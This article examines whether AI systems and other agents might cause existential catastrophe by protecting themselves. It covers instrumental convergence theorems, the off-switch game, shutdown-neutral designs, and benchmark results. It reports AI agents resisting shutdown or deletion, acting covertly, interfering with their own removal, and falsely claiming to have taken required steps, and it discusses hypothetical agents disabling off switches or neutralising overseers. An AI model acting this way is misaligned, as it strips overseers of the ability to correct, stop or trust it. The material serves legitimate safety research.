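# Can a powerful agent that is not hostile pose an existential risk by protecting itself?

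## Hostile, indifferent and survival-first agents

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Such a disaster could come from an agent that seeks it, or from one with no ill will that does something terrible to keep itself in existence. "Agent" here means anything that pursues goals and chooses its actions accordingly, such as an artificial intelligence (AI) system, a state or a political leader. Self-preservation is behaviour that prevents, delays or reverses the agent's own destruction, shutdown, replacement or removal, whatever the agent's reason. Examples include a government that fires its missiles because it expects an attack, and a computer program that disables its off switch to finish a task.

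### What counts as existential

The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave an early version in *Existential Risks* (2002). *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes his 2013 version, which covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development".

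The word "permanent" excludes many disasters. Bostrom classed a world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade, as endurable. Either would be horrible and might destroy a persecuted group, but humanity as a whole could eventually recover. Most of the harm that rulers and states do to protect themselves is also recoverable, so showing that self-preservation causes wars is not enough to show that it poses an existential risk.

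Existential catastrophes also include outcomes that humanity survives. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) describes a nuclear war or pandemic after which the survivors live at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns, and a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to control the whole world permanently. People living in the early years of a world dictatorship couldn't be sure it would last. Greaves answers that risk is forward-looking, so if some kind of takeover has a high chance of destroying most of the future's value, making it less likely reduces existential risk, even though no one could confirm the catastrophe at the time.

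Greaves also notes that AI replacing humanity need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the successors were intelligent and sentient. That view is compatible with Bostrom's wording, which concerns intelligent life from Earth. Under the definition at the top, however, human extinction counts regardless of who comes afterwards.

### Three kinds of agent

A hostile agent values harming others as an end in itself. An indifferent agent gives others' welfare no weight. A survival-first agent may give others' welfare some weight but ranks its own survival above theirs.

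True hostility is what Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton call "spite" in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. A state that retaliates only to discourage the next attack is not spiteful in this sense, because it does harm only as a means. They judge that a general, unconditional wish to impose large costs on others is rare in humans, but that a desire to punish perceived wrongdoers is very common and that hatred of outgroups has contributed to genocides. An AI system could also become spiteful, for instance if developers keep whichever agent scores highest relative to its rivals, since an agent could then improve its chances of being kept by hurting the others.

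*What is malevolence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, groups hostility with indifference. It defines malevolence as a tendency to disvalue, or fail to value, others' well-being, and treats it as a continuum. Some people do fall at the hostile end. In one set of more than 37,000 survey responses that the essay cites, over 16% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if they suffered too. Grouping the two is reasonable for the essay's purpose, which is keeping dangerous people away from power, but it is less useful for working out what would make a dangerous agent stop.

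### Survival as an end and as a means

An agent can value survival for itself, as a final goal, or because staying around helps with something else, as an instrumental goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, observes that agents with human-like motives often seem to do the first. Artificial agents need not. A designer could build one that places no final value on its survival and cares only about calculating digits of pi, and it would still have some reason to stay in operation, since a machine that has stopped calculates nothing. (How far that reasoning extends across different goals is the question of instrumental convergence.)

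Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, gives the purely instrumental case an exact form. Take two states of the world, s and s′, that are identical except that the agent is running in s and not in s′. Let U be the value the agent puts on a state and G the degree to which the state achieves its goal. The agent has no final interest in survival if, for every such pair,

U(s) − U(s′) = G(s) − G(s′).

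The agent then prefers to continue exactly as much as continuing helps its other goals. Mao uses "indifference" to describe an agent's attitude to its own existence, whereas the indifferent agent defined earlier is indifferent to everybody else.

The difference shows up when a replacement is available. People don't usually see an equally competent successor as a substitute for staying alive, but Bostrom points out that the survival of one particular copy of a software agent may hardly matter as long as something with the same goals carries on. Such an agent might resist changes to its goals much more strongly than being switched off.

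### A rule for when protection becomes harmful

A simple decision rule makes these distinctions easier to handle. It is an illustration, not a finding from the literature. Suppose an agent can take a protective step that would harm others. It takes the step when

D × V > w × L + c,

where D is the gain in its chance of survival, V the value it puts on surviving, L the loss to others, w the weight it gives them, and c its own cost of acting. Let V = 100, L = 1,000 and c = 0.5. A step that adds two percentage points to the chance of survival (D = 0.02) is then worth 2 to the agent.

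| Agent | w | w × L + c | Acts at D = 0.02? | Acts at D = 0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | −0.001 | −0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Survival-first, slight concern for others | 0.001 | 1.5 | Yes | No |
| Survival-first, ten times that concern | 0.01 | 10.5 | No | No |

The last column is the reason for keeping hostility and indifference apart. Once the step no longer improves the agent's chance of survival, the indifferent agent gains nothing by it and would still have to pay the cost, so it stops. The hostile agent carries on, because the harm itself is worth 1 to it and the step costs only 0.5. Removing the threat disarms the first agent and not the second. (An indifferent agent may still hurt people for reasons unrelated to its safety, which the rule does not cover.)

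The bottom row shows that ranking its own survival first does not determine whether an agent takes the harmful step either. That agent would take the step if the choice were between certain survival and certain death (D = 1), since 100 is more than 10.5. It would refuse if the step raised its chance of survival by two percentage points, or by any amount up to 10.5 points. Only an agent that gave its survival absolute priority, with V effectively unlimited, would do anything for any improvement in that chance.

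V also depends on why the agent wants to survive. Suppose the agent cares only about a project worth 100 if completed. If the project would fail without the agent, V is 100. If a successor would achieve 98, V is 2 and the step is worth 0.04, so even an indifferent agent will not give up 0.5 to take it.

The weight w has a precedent in economics. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, modelled people as caring about their own payoff plus a coefficient times everyone else's: positive for an altruist, zero for a selfish player, negative for a spiteful one. One test was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Selfish players should accept almost any offer, yet real ones often turn down stingy ones. A fixed coefficient did not fit the data. Levine's weight on an opponent's payoff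 is instead

(a + λb) / (1 + λ),

where a is the player's own coefficient, b is what the player believes the opponent's to be, and λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much that belief matters. With λ = 0.5, a mild altruist (a = 0.2) who faces someone believed to be spiteful (b = −0.6) ends up with a weight of about −0.07. So w need not be a fixed trait. Suspicion alone can push it below zero.

Levine also warned that a linear formula would be unsuitable where the stakes were large, which is a problem for a rule about existential risk. If an agent's concern grows in proportion to the loss, a tiny weight is enough to hold it back. With L at a million and D at 0.02, any w above 0.0000015 stops the step. If concern levels off, so that the agent minds a million deaths little more than a thousand, that protection disappears. The numbers in the table illustrate how the formula works and are not estimates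 for any real agent.

### Four conditions

An agent's self-preservation can endanger everyone only if the agent has enough power, faces a real or perceived threat, has no easier way to be safe, and gives too little weight to others.

The rule has no variable for power, but power determines which steps an agent can take. A weak agent's harmful step would mostly fail, leaving D near zero, and could not do existential damage even if it worked. Competence matters as well as access to weapons or machines. Clark (2026) points out in *The Veto Variable* that two agents with the same final goal can differ greatly in how dangerous they are if only one of them can model the people who control it.

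D is the agent's own estimate, so it rises above zero when the agent perceives a threat, whether or not the threat is real. The severity of the threat also matters, through V. *SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 AI models in simulated conversations in which a person asked the model to make a decision about itself. The model's self-preservation blocked the outcome the person needed in 24% of episodes when it faced deletion and 12% when it faced restriction. This difference is in the expected direction, but simulated workplace decisions are very different from a struggle over anyone's existence.

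The condition about cheaper ways is needed because the rule compares one step with doing nothing, while real agents have other options. If a harmless precaution gives the same two points of survival at a cost of 1, the agent with w = 0.001 prefers it, because it nets 1 instead of 0.5. The indifferent agent still takes the harmful step, which nets 1.5, but it too would switch if the precaution cost only 0.4. Clark makes the same point about an AI system whose overseers can stop it. Whether it removes them, obeys them, makes itself indispensable or influences them depends on how the costs of these options compare, not on the incentive alone. "Cheaper" means cheaper to the agent, and an indifferent agent doesn't count everyone else's losses as a cost.

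Sceptics object most to assumptions about w, the weight the agent gives to others, and with reason. Thorstad argues that "survival would help with some goal" does not imply "the agent will resist shutdown", because the agent may also care about human welfare or human wishes. The inference is weakest when resisting would cause an existential catastrophe, since that would wreck many of the goals an agent might have. Anyone who predicts that the agent would resist anyway needs to explain what it values and how much, which requires a premise about w.

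There is little evidence about w in AI systems. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tried to measure something like it by estimating exchange rates between outcomes, and found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since superseded, valued its own well-being above that of many humans, including the average middle-class American. A weight inferred from such comparisons may differ from the weight a system acts on.

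Good character does not guarantee restraint either. In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) trained language models on one of three sets of principles, which described a virtuous agent in Aristotle's sense, a subordinate agent, or a generic helpful and harmless assistant. The virtuous models did especially well on ordinary safety tests, such as refusing to help with weapons or harassment. But with more training, they also showed more of the traits that would be dangerous in a very powerful system, such as wanting freedom from monitoring and seeking more capability. The subordinate models showed the fewest of those traits but were the easiest to misuse. Part of this result follows from the training principles, since the virtuous set explicitly includes autonomy and self-worth as values. The study still shows that a model can be decent to the people it talks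 to and object to being controlled.

Clark adds a harder case, in which the agent's goal is everyone's welfare. Such a goal rules out killing people but does little to discourage quietly neutralising the few who can switch the agent off. If 8,000 people out of 8 billion hold that power, and the goal adds up welfare across the population, the harm to them counts for about a millionth of the total. L is then so small that even a large w does not prevent the step. The argument applies only to an agent that treats its goal as settled and sees no value in correction. Whether the result would be an existential catastrophe depends on how much of humanity's potential lies in governing itself.

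None of the four conditions requires malice, though malice would make any of this worse. In the table, a weight of w = 0 or a small positive weight is enough. The conditions don't require consciousness either. Clark requires only goal-directedness, meaning behaviour that closely approximates the pursuit of some objective, and a state can meet that standard without having feelings of its own. A survival instinct is also unnecessary, because an unfinished task can supply V. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues trace the incentive to the objective. They add that a system that is only playing a character with a survival instinct can do real harm once it has tools to act with.

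## Why agents with other goals protect themselves

An unfinished task gives an agent a reason to stay in operation. Instrumental convergence is the broader thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to share some instrumental goals, and survival is the usual first example. If the thesis is correct, people don't need to know a machine's final goals to predict that it will tend to protect itself.

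An agent that chooses whatever gives its goal the best chance has a reason to keep itself running, because almost any goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent is there to work toward it. Once the agent stops, the goal depends entirely on what everyone and everything else happens to do. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom gave it a general form in 2012. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues explain that Omohundro's reasoning applies even to a robot that doesn't care about life or death as such. They quote their co-author Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

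Survival would not help some agents, such as one that wants its own destruction or one whose task is already complete. Bostrom claimed only that survival helps with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. His list of convergent goals also includes keeping one's current goals, becoming more intelligent, developing technology and acquiring resources.

Bostrom's thesis is that survival would help with most goals and that agents are therefore likely to pursue it. Gallow separates these two claims in *Instrumental Divergence*. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but isn't at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because trying would take too much time and might fail. Similarly, an agent can find survival useful without being willing to give up much for it. The first claim is fairly easy to defend, and in most of the formal work, researchers try to get closer to establishing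 the second.

### Counting goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized the thesis mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite list of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for each state. Shutdown is a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. They examine how the agent's best course of action changes as they rearrange the rewards among the states.

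Suppose, for example, that an agent maximises its long-run average reward. It can enter a shutdown state or either of two rooms, and can stay permanently wherever it goes. The three places carry rewards of 3, 2 and 1, in some order, and the agent goes to the one with the reward of 3. The rewards can be assigned in six ways, and shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, so the agent stays on in the other four. With 99 rooms, it would choose shutdown in 1% of arrangements.

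Their theorem generalises this. For any assignment of rewards, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards make it best to end up somewhere other than the shutdown state as make it best to end up there. If there are at least two other places to settle, then for at least one assignment, strictly more rearrangements favour ending up somewhere else. One example is Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player. If the rules of movement stay the same but the scoring is scrambled, most scorings still favour avoiding the ghosts, because death leads to one frozen screen while survival leads to thousands of other situations.

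They also define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s, V* is the largest total reward the agent could collect from s onwards, and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much later rewards count. E is an average over possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has power 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can either stay put or move to one other state and stay there has power 2/3, the average of the better of two draws, so by this measure the agent has more power there than when it is shut down.

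The theorem about shutdown assumes that the agent behaves optimally, always knows which state it is in, and cares only about its long-run average reward. It also assumes that shutdown is a single state and counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks rarely let an agent observe everything, that trained systems are rarely optimal, and that designers try to choose good rewards. They conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents which care enough about the future would accumulate resources at others' expense. They also don't claim to know when an agent that seeks power in their sense would take power from others.

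Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) added training to the model to try to bring it closer to real systems. As Thorstad describes their argument, training fixes the rewards an agent has learned for the states it visited but leaves the rewards for all other states open. If every reward function that fits the training is equally likely, the same counting applies whenever the agent reaches a state it did not visit in training, so the more states it could then reach and stay in, the less likely it is to accept shutdown.

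### The off-switch game

The counting argument applies to agents whose goals could be anything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead study a robot whose only aim is to benefit a particular human. The robot is considering an action but is unsure how much it would help or harm the human. It can act at once and bypass its off switch, announce the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the human can let it proceed or press the switch.

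Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the robot waits and the human makes no mistakes, the good action goes ahead and the bad one doesn't, so waiting is worth 6. Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whichever kind of action it is. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

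That exceeds 2 as long as e is below 0.4, which is also the robot's own chance of being wrong about the action. The two match because, when the possible gain and loss are the same size, a robot that leans towards acting should defer exactly when the human is less likely to be wrong than it is.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Defers if e is below |
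|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10e | 0.4 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 − 10e | 0.1 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | 0.01 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10e | never |

Suppose a robot is certain that its action is worth +10. Deferring to a human who wrongly switches it off even once in a thousand decisions lowers its expected payoff by 0.01, so it prefers to disable the off switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, the robot never does better by disabling the switch if the human is perfectly rational, and it does strictly better by deferring if it also thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the robot is certain of the action's value, deferring is best only when the human is perfectly rational. Their model of imperfect humans is more realistic than a fixed error rate e, because people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The human lets an action of value U proceed with probability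 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where β measures how erratic the human is. In the example, an error rate of 0.4 corresponds to a β of about 25.

The robot's incentive to defer comes from the information in the human's decision. A switch that went off at random would give the robot no information about whether its plan was good, so the robot would have no reason to leave the switch connected. Some humans' decisions are almost as uninformative. The paper gives the example of a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

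*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a tradeoff in how uncertain a robot should be about what people want. A robot that is too sure has little reason to let an irrational human stop it, while one that is too unsure defers so often that it isn't much use. Sven Neth (2025) adds that a robot might not value learning what people want, or might not expect to learn it correctly from what they do.

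This robot puts no final value on its own survival and cares only about the human, yet it disables the switch if it is confident enough in its own judgement. So even a well-meaning agent can protect itself, without the indifference to others that makes many imagined AI systems dangerous. The game's remedy is to make the robot uncertain about what the human wants, but this only works if the robot cares about what the human wants. An indifferent agent would learn the same thing from the human's decision but have no reason to act on it.

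### Thornley's theorem

Elliott Thornley (2024) takes up agents in general, whether or not they care about anyone. Thornley imagines a button that shuts the agent down when somebody presses it. The agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. Thorstad lists six assumptions behind the result, which amount to the following:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
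- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of the better of two prospects.
- Moving probability between prospects it likes equally makes no difference to it.
- It plans by predicting what it would choose later and working backwards.
- It doesn't mind tampering with the button as such, only what comes of it.

Under these conditions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

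Even a slight preference for staying on can lead an agent to interfere with its shutdown button. Suppose the agent values staying on at 10 and being shut down at 9.9, and that interfering would cut the chance of someone pressing the button from 50% to 10% with no downside for the agent. Its expected value is 9.95 if it leaves the button alone and 9.99 if it interferes, so it interferes. An agent that cares about results will seldom expect to do exactly as well switched off as running, and most useful agents will presumably expect to do better running. On these assumptions, they will try to stop people from pressing the button.

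But the advantage of interfering is only 0.04, so the agent would leave the button alone if interfering also meant losing 0.05. Like the decision rule in the previous section, this result shows which way the agent leans, and how far it would go depends on what it would lose by interfering.

### Would an agent with unknown goals choose to survive?

Gallow questions whether such agents would lean toward protecting themselves at all. If we know nothing about a superintelligent agent's desires, Gallow argues, we should treat them as random, with no outcome more likely to please it than any other. The agent is then equally likely to prefer either of two acts with different expected consequences, so in a one-off choice it is as likely to accept shutdown as to resist it.

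Gallow finds some weaker tendencies. Under slightly stronger assumptions, an agent with random desires is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In many decisions it is also more likely to keep its current desires than to change them, and to favour choices that lead to further choices. For example, if an agent can take one prize today or wait and choose among nine others, and each of the ten is equally likely to be its favourite, it will wait nine times out of ten.

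Gallow shows that a preference for further choices, though it resembles a survival instinct, can lead an agent to risk death. For example, an agent may have to choose between a safe option, which ends the game, and a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. Most of the possible plans involve playing the first round, so an agent with random desires will probably play it.

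*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives the best formal defence of survival as a convergent goal. Tarsney describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries open to it, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. A dead agent has only one lottery, since it can no longer affect anything. A living agent can usually get that same lottery by doing nothing, and it also has others. Survival is therefore at least as good as death, whatever the agent wants, and may be better. Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely than not to choose a position that offers every lottery another position offers and more. If the extra lotteries extend the old ones in every direction, an agent with any preferences at all is practically certain to choose the larger set, and would accept some sacrifice or risk to get it.

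Gallow and Tarsney disagree more about what an agent might care about than about the mathematics. Gallow's agent can have desires about how an outcome comes about, so it may prefer dying to living on and doing nothing. Tarsney treats the two options as the same lottery, which he calls an idealisation. His version is more natural for a goal like curing a disease, which is equally fulfilled whether or not the agent is around. But it applies less well to resisting shutdown than to survival as such. If an agent disables its off switch and then does nothing, the outcome still differs from accepting shutdown, because the people around it now know they can't turn it off.

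Tarsney also shows that no notion of power is enough to predict how an unknown agent will choose in every case, because the better position can depend on the agent's goals. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other two with a chance of 1/2 each. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/5 and leaves the others at 1/5 each. An agent that would be happy with all but one outcome prefers the first position, where it is certain to get an outcome it likes instead of having a 4/5 chance. An agent that wants a single outcome prefers the second, where its chance is 3/5 instead of 1/2.

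The uncertainty shrinks when an agent could gain nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome. Most agents would want that power unless they already expected to do well without it or trying to get it meant giving up a great deal. Tarsney accepts that convergence may be of little use for predicting what AI systems will do when power is spread among many actors and seizing it is dangerous.

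Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne grant that Gallow's results weaken the traditional argument when the agent's goals are completely unknown, but reply that the agent's circumstances can strengthen it again. People might constantly destroy and replace AI systems, take the products of their labour and frustrate their goals. A desire for self-preservation would then be more likely to end in catastrophe. This claim is more modest than Bostrom's, and more useful, since people have some control over how they treat the systems they build. *The Veto Variable* replies more narrowly that even Gallow's analysis finds biases towards keeping desires and towards having more choices later.

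Nathaniel Sharadin (2025) objects to the idea of "promoting" a goal, which these arguments take for granted. An act might promote a goal by making it more likely to be achieved, or by fitting with it in some other way, and Sharadin argues that neither account supports the alarming conclusions. Anyone who claims that survival promotes almost every goal must therefore explain what promotion is and show that the claim holds on that account.

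*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes the idea that a rational agent will protect its goals. It argues that failing to take the means to a goal is irrational only while the agent has that goal, so an agent doesn't fail in this way by abandoning the goal. A defender can answer that the agent still has the old goal when it decides whether to allow the change, and can foresee the result. Gallow's agents reason this way when they turn out to favour keeping their desires. Whether or not this answer succeeds, the objection doesn't affect an agent's reasons to survive. It bears more on whether an AI system would let people retrain it, which may matter more than shutdown for a system that can have successors.

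### From avoiding shutdown to causing a catastrophe

Even if most agents have some reason to avoid shutdown, Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that this is far from enough to support arguments for existential risk. Those arguments would have to show that agents would pursue power even to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no chance of being caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law matter too.

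*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that an agent may also care about people, which points to the same gap. Bostrom's premise is about individual goals, so Thorstad says the argument needs a stronger premise, that survival serves an agent's whole set of goals. This would be true even when survival leads to a catastrophe only if the agent gives no final value to human welfare or human wishes, or has other goals that can outweigh a catastrophe, and convergence does not imply either condition.

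*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the related objection that convergence scenarios tend to involve a mind with one overriding goal that determines everything else it pursues. Humans and other evolved agents have no single measure of what they value. AI systems may not resemble evolved minds in this respect, but there is also little reason to assume that they will resemble a paperclip maximiser, the stock example of a machine with a single goal.

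An agent with a mix of goals may still protect itself. A system that values human welfare may want to stay on because it mistakenly thinks people need it, like the overconfident robot in the off-switch game. Additional goals can give an agent more reasons to accept shutdown, but they also give it more tasks that a shutdown would interrupt.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad also challenges the theorems of Turner and colleagues directly. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does something like count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the counting argument predicts that most agents will go there and stay. If that prediction is right, building a Dreamland would be an easy fix for the danger. But a sophisticated agent might see that the states in Dreamland are much the same and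 value them about equally, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to what agents would do. Thorstad finds this second answer more plausible, and that seems right.

A related problem is that the theorem considers rearrangements of an agent's rewards but has no model of training. Thorstad argues that what matters is which values the agent could easily have acquired through its training. Suppose a decent person could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most rearrangements of that person's values would put a crime first, because three of the four options are crimes. It doesn't follow that decent people nearly turned out to be criminals.

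Krakovna and Kramar's result includes training, but Thorstad thinks it gives training too little influence. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. The result rules out this kind of generalisation by assuming that all rewards consistent with training are equally likely. Thorstad's reply works well for situations that resemble training, but it is less reassuring about a system's first real chance to escape human control, because training may have included few similar situations. Thorstad accepts that more experience of shutdown requests during training might help.

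Thorstad responds to Thornley with the example of a dog. The dog wants to eat something disgusting it has found on a walk, but it wants something different once it is told to drop it, and it obeys. Similarly, an artificial agent might generally prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once somebody asks it to, because the request would be evidence that something terrible may happen if it continues. An agent that respects people's wishes would also no longer be indifferent to tampering with the button, so the last of the six assumptions would fail. Thornley replies that it would be hard to create an agent that always does what people want, or to train one to dislike tampering. Thorstad answers that the dog doesn't always obey either, but "he will not eat me", so full obedience isn't necessary.

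A small chance of catastrophe can make even a confident agent cautious, provided the catastrophe counts as a loss to the agent. In the off-switch game, when the possible gain and loss were both 10, a robot that was 99% confident its action was good deferred only to a human who erred less than once in a hundred decisions. If the possible loss is 500 instead, acting at once is worth 4.9 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 14.9e, where e is the human's error rate. The robot then defers to a human who errs up to about a third of the time.

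Thorstad's reply does not cover agents that fail to meet that condition. An indifferent agent can understand that people are asking it to stop because they are in danger, and still see no reason to comply. Another difficulty is that an agent that expects a request could remove people's ability to make it. Thornley's argument still applies before any request arrives, if the agent meets his assumptions. Respect for human wishes might rule out tampering at that stage too, but the sceptic needs to show that the agent will have such respect.

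Defenders also dispute how much they have to prove. Tarsney observes that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. If we don't know an agent's motives, Tarsney suggests, it seems as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it. Cappelen and colleagues say that convergence is one consideration among several, and that they need it to lower the chance of successful alignment (giving AI systems values compatible with ours) by only a few percentage points. They break the problem into three questions: how likely an AI system is to seek power and self-preservation, how likely people are to treat it very badly, and how likely a catastrophe is if both happen.

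Those are reasonable replies to the objection that convergence doesn't prove catastrophe, but they don't provide the missing probabilities. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of a language model at different stages of its training, reasonably concludes that the criticisms don't refute the safety concern but do change what its defenders have to show with evidence. Whether a particular system would cause a catastrophe to avoid being shut down depends on what it values and how strongly, which the theorems take as given.

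### Removing the incentive

Another response is to build agents that have no reason to resist shutdown. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues tried to alter an agent's goals so that it would let people switch it off but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, that approach can at best leave the agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Any slight advantage to either option would end that indifference.

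Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson (2025) propose agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. People would get such an agent to do useful work by promising to switch it off afterwards. If it became able to take control of its own off switch, it would turn itself off, which would also alert its developers. This agent corresponds to the one in Thornley's theorem that presses its shutdown button.

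A shutdown-seeking agent might threaten people, or do something alarming, so that they turn it off sooner. Goldstein and Robinson argue that developers can manage this problem. It differs from the usual problem, because such an agent would gain nothing from running forever in a world without people. But a powerful agent can do serious harm before it is shut down, so wanting to be shut down doesn't by itself make it safe.

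Thornley proposes an agent with incomplete preferences. It can prefer one history to another when both last the same time, but it has no preference between a shorter history and a longer one. This differs from liking them equally. Someone who likes two holidays equally will choose whichever becomes a dollar cheaper, whereas someone who can't compare them may remain undecided even after the discount. Similarly, this agent prefers two coins to one in a short run, but the extra coin doesn't make it prefer the short run to a long one. Thornley's theorem doesn't apply to this agent because it never prefers staying on to stopping.

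Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, turned this idea into a training method, which Thorstad describes. They reward agents in small grid worlds for two properties. "Usefulness" compares the coins the agent collects with the most it could have collected in a run of that length. "Neutrality" is highest when the agent is equally likely to bring about each possible length, and has the formula

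Neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l),

where Pr(l) is the probability that the run lasts l steps. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

A neutral agent may still postpone shutdown. If its run has two possible lengths and it loses nothing by postponing, a perfectly neutral agent postpones half the time. But it shouldn't give anything up to do so. If interfering with the shutdown button meant collecting one fewer coin at either length, the agent would do worse in both cases, and its usefulness would fall. The design relies on real resistance to shutdown causing a similar loss, which seems plausible where the agent would have to deceive or fight people to stay on.

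Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up too much performance. They resemble a tax dodger who reasons that he is better off not having paid, whether or not he goes to jail. He ignores that not paying makes jail more likely, just as a neutral agent ignores how its actions affect how long it will run. Suppose a short run offers 1 coin and a long one offers 10. An ordinary agent always extends the run and collects 10. A neutral agent extends it half the time and averages 5.5, yet both get the top score for usefulness, because the score compares them only with the best result for each length. If the long run offered 1,000 coins, the neutral agent would average 500.5 instead of 1,000. If there were ten possible lengths and only one offered any coins, it would average a tenth of what was available.

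Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one. In Thorstad's example, the agent also decides whether to continue. Where people decide how long a system runs, they can extend a valuable run themselves, and a neutral agent has no reason to object. The loss is harder to avoid when the work depends on the agent keeping itself running, as on a long mission out of contact with its operators.

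## Tests of self-preservation in AI systems

Researchers test how far real AI systems would go to stay in operation. They put language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, in situations where doing the job properly would get the model shut down, replaced or restricted. The model usually works as an agent, so it can use tools such as email or a command line as well as write text. In most of these tests, the employer, the colleagues and the threat are fictional.

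Many models protect themselves at least some of the time, but it is harder to say why. A model that stalls when a person asks it to delete itself may be trying to preserve itself. It may also be trying to finish its task, looking after people who depend on it, misreading an ambiguous instruction, or imitating familiar stories about machines that refuse to die.

### Decisions about the agent itself

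Zhang and colleagues built their SurvAIval benchmark from 142 scenarios in which a simulated person leaves an agent to make a decision about itself. In one, an agent that checks drug doses for a hospital pharmacy finds faults in its own work and has to file a safety report that will get it deactivated. The agent learns the consequences from its tools. The person then stays silent, and the conversation ends after at most 20 turns.

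A second AI model reads each episode and scores how far the agent went to avoid the outcome the person needed, from 0 if it took the step promptly to 3 if it refused or thwarted the step. Any score of 1 or more counts as self-preservation, so the total includes agents that protested and then complied. A separate mechanical check of the tool records shows whether the step happened.

The 15 models showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes. In 70% of those cases, or about 18% of all episodes, the step never happened. Rates ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for its older Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models did not always have lower rates. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 had a rate of 61%, higher than the earlier Claude Haiku 4.5, while Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates.

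The two models with the highest rates, Gemini 3.1 Pro (64%) and Claude Haiku 5.5 (61%), behaved quite differently. Haiku mostly stalled, and in 43% of its cases it handed the decision back to the person. Zhang and colleagues count this as delay because the person had already delegated the decision, but they accept that it can be reasonable. Gemini acted covertly in 55% of its cases and directly interfered with its own removal in 46%. It prevented the outcome in nearly nine cases out of ten, so its rate is much more worrying than Haiku's.

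Of the nine kinds of decision in the benchmark, agents most often resisted giving up access or computing power, in 69% of episodes. Accepting shutdown ranked only near the middle for resistance. Acquiring resources is another of Bostrom's convergent goals, so this result roughly fits his theory, but agents that were simply reluctant to lose useful tools in the middle of a job would behave the same way.

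What the agents said often did not match what they did. In 35% of the self-preservation cases, the agent promised to take the step but never did, and in another 9% it claimed to have already taken it. Some of these cases may reflect limited ability, since a weak model can end the conversation too early.

### Own fate, unfinished work or other people

When agents resisted, they most often cited what would happen to them (37% of self-preservation cases), followed by the task (30%) and other people (19%). To test whether these reasons mattered, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 12 scenarios, removing one of eight pressures in each new version. Replacing permanent deletion with a restricted mode had the largest effect, and accounts for the fall in blocked outcomes from 24% to 12% mentioned earlier. It also cut the cases in which agents cited their own fate from 10% of all episodes to 3%, while those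 in which they cited the task stayed at 12%.

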